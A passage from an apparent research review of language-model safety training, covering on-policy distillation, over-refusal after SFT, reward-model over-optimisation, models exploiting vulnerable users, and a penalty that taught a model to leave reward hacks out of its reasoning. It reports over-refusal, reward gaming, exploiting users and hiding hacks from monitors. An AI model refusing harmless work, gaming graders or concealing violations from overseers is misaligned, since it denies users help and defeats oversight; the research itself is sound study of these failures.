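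SFT already prevented most jailbreaks, so the methods differ more clearly in their side effects. After SFT against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored below 10% on tests of science, maths and following instructions. SFT against sycophancy lowered its scores on the same tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by about 7 at most. The jailbreak data contained only 100 requests, all harmful, and SFT made this model refuse many more harmless ones, which may partly explain the scores below 10%.

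The SFT model in this comparison was trained on its own saved answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about demonstrations written by people. The two versions also differ in both their loss and their samples. Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with DPO or with reinforcement learning on safety rewards. Their method works only if some version of the prompt already gets the right behaviour from the model, because otherwise the teacher has no such behaviour to transfer.

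### The cost in reasoning ability

Researchers call the loss of ability after safety training the "safety tax". In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (May 2026), Fu, Yu and colleagues trace part of this loss to off-policy SFT. Their method also uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction that encourages refusal when the request is harmful, and an instruction to be helpful when it is harmless. They chose the refusal instruction from 30 candidates by measuring how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

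They trained five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared the results with two kinds of SFT. These are the averages over the five models:

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| SFT on the model's own saved answers | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
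| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

SFT on the larger model's answers lowered reasoning performance by 4.5 points. Training on the model's own saved answers recovered only one of those points, and training on newly generated responses recovered three more.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to where in a response its safety is determined. They compared the original model's predictions with those of a copy given a safety instruction, and found the largest differences in the first ten tokens, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT gives every token the same coefficient, so in a long answer most of its updates concern wording unrelated to safety. Distillation makes large changes only where the teacher's and learner's predictions differ. This explanation supports the distillation loss as much as the use of fresh samples, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

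A later test found no such advantage in reasoning. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) compared the same on-policy method with SFT on saved answers in three models. The on-policy method was again safer, with safe responses to 89% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 70% to 93% for SFT. But it refused two to four times as many harmless requests, and its reasoning scores were slightly lower than SFT's on two of the three models. GRPO, which also trains on current samples, had lower reasoning scores than SFT on two models, so training on fresh samples does not by itself protect reasoning.

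Liu and colleagues also found that once the learner has written a long stretch of a harmful answer, even a teacher with a safety instruction often fails to steer it back. They therefore cut responses off at 128 tokens early in training and allowed longer ones only when the teacher could steer at least 75% of them back to safety. They also limited the updates to the roughly 2% of tokens that signal refusal, caution or risk. With both changes, reasoning scores stayed within about a point of the untrained model's, and 91% to 98% of responses to harmful requests were safe.

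*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between training on demonstrations and training on a model's own outputs. Both methods started from a written safety policy. For SFT, a stronger model wrote demonstrations that followed the policy. For on-policy training, the learner wrote the responses, and a copy of it with the policy in its prompt served as the teacher. On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 31.5% to 8.0%, and on-policy training reduced it to 7.0%. SFT also lowered the average score on three tests of general ability from 43.8% to 38.0%, while on-policy training raised it slightly, to 44.6%. GRPO left that score nearly unchanged, at 43.6%.

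Training on fixed preference pairs did even worse in one comparison. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) added a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations to create a teacher that refuses everything. They then distilled this teacher into the learner using only 100 harmful prompts and 50 refusal-related tokens of the vocabulary. The rate of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while DPO on a mixture of safety and helpfulness pairs raised it to 8.9%. On Llama-3-8B, distillation lowered the rate only from 3.8% to 3.5%, while DPO raised it to 15.8%. This resembles the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues saw after DPO, although the pairs here also covered helpfulness.

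The model's own outputs therefore look like the better source of data when a prompt can already make the model behave safely. None of these experiments used demonstrations written by people, and the largest model had about 30 billion parameters.

### What a good safety score leaves open

An average attack success rate can make a model look much safer than it is. After Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on-policy, human-written jailbreak templates succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts. But an attacker who tried every template would have succeeded on 62% of the 159 harmful requests.

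Protection also varied with the type of attack. Prefilling forces the model to continue from an unsafe opening, and on-policy training reduced its success to zero on two models. One would expect on-policy training to work best against this attack, since it concentrates on the opening tokens. PAIR uses a model to rewrite the request after each failure, and on-policy training did worse than SFT against it on three of the five models.

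All these tests use requests that are recognisably about safety. They don't show how a model would act as an agent, halfway through a long task, when breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in safety training. It would then do well on safety tests because it can tell those from ordinary tasks too.

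### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Reward gaming, also known as reward hacking or specification gaming, means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not want. It doesn't require intent to cheat. When the model happens to produce responses that the judge overrates, they get high scores and the update makes them more likely. The next batch contains more of them, so training can strengthen them further.

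Suppose a model gives an accurate answer 99% of the time and a flattering, wrong one 1% of the time. The judge wrongly scores the flattering answer higher, at 1.5 against 1 for the accurate one. Under the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy flatters 1.6% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 strengthens the optimisation, and the same scoring error then leads the optimal policy to flatter 60% of the time.

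Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

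$$\text{gold score}=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the score starts at zero. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to zero at about 148. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it acted much like stopping early, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this might depend on their settings.

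Over-optimisation becomes a safety problem when the overrated responses are harmful. For example, a chatbot that learns to approve of whatever a user wants to do can hurt someone, while a summary that is too long only wastes the reader's time.

### Offline training over-optimises too

A model trained offline can't discover a judge's mistakes by trial and error, because nothing scores its new responses, but it can still get worse with too much training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and a third offline loss. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model, often within the first pass through the data. The curves resembled those from RLHF, and Tang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with both online and offline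 training.

The cause is different, however. With DPO, probability can drift to responses that nobody has judged, some of which will be bad, whereas online training moves the model towards responses that the judge has wrongly approved.

In online training, bad responses appear among the samples, where people can read them and correct the judge. In offline training, developers find them only if they deliberately sample from the model. However, online training selects for responses that the judge wrongly rates highly, while offline drift does not.

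### When harmful shortcuts are too rare to learn

Sampling can also protect a model, because online training can't reinforce a response that never appears. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens examined this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), using GRPO to train 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users wanted approval for something harmful or one-sided, and the other half wanted sound advice. The reward was another model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. In the two settings that involved personal advice, asking the user questions also raised the score, so the reward did not force the model to do harm.

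They then measured how much more the model encouraged harm, or echoed the user's politics, with the users who wanted approval. The effect of model size depended on the setting:

| Setting | How the model can identify these users | Correlation between size and exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Its notes describe the user as easily influenced | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice | From the user's writing style | +0.81 |
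| Political questions | From the user's writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as therapists but more in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general chatbot step by step. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation. When they also added explicit notes about vulnerability and gave the two groups the same writing style, larger models exploited users less, much as in the therapy setting. They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit signs of vulnerability but are better at noticing and exploiting subtle ones.

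Safety training seems to be what protected models in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. Safety training could work by making harmful responses too rare for later training to reinforce. Each run included about 1,500 responses to users who wanted approval. By a rough calculation, a model that encourages harm once in 10,000 responses has only a 14% chance of doing so at all during the run. If it does so once in 100, training has about 15 examples to reinforce.

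The experiments show that model size and general capability help in some settings and backfire in others. They do not show the same for safety training, although the paper's title suggests it. Eshuijs and colleagues tested models without safety training only in the therapy setting, and those models also lacked ordinary instruction training. They also conclude that off-policy training would bypass the protection. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a dataset can contain exploits that the model would never write.

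A check before training would have missed some of the problem. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no exploitation at the start. The 4-billion-parameter model showed none for the first half of the run, then became more exploitative than the smallest models. Encouragement comes in degrees, so a model may become exploitative through a series of slightly warmer responses, none of them rare. Most of the seven safety measures compared did not predict the outcome either. A sycophancy test did, but reliably only for the general chatbot.

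### Penalties that hide the problem

Training can penalise bad behaviour whenever a monitor detects it, but Baum points out that breaking a rule can still increase the expected reward if the monitor is imperfect. Suppose a violation earns an extra reward of 1, a detected violation incurs a penalty of 5, and the monitor detects 10% of violations. The expected penalty is 0.5, so a violation still gains 0.5 on average. Raising detection to 30% increases the expected penalty to 1.5, which is more than the violation earns. However, training then favours whichever violations the monitor still misses, so more training can make the model less safe.

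*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar result at Google, where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and not part of any released model. Over the run, the frequency of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

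If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of hacking did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

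### How serious is the risk?

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study that introduced RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *"Sock puppets": the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, November 2026). He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to get high scores by any means might eventually do better by deceiving or overpowering the people who grade it.

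A more optimistic view is that reward gaming is an ordinary engineering fault, which developers can measure and reduce with each new model. Some recent evidence supports this. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. According to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

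Much of the disagreement is about whether people will keep noticing when a grader is wrong. New human labels can correct a reward model that overrates flattery, because people can recognise flattery. They may not recognise a subtle flaw in a large program or a research result, and then new labels would repeat the mistake. A falling measured rate of cheating can mean that models cheat less or that they have become better at hiding it, as in Google's small run. To tell the difference, developers need checks that they never use as a training signal, such as hidden tests of whether the work was done.
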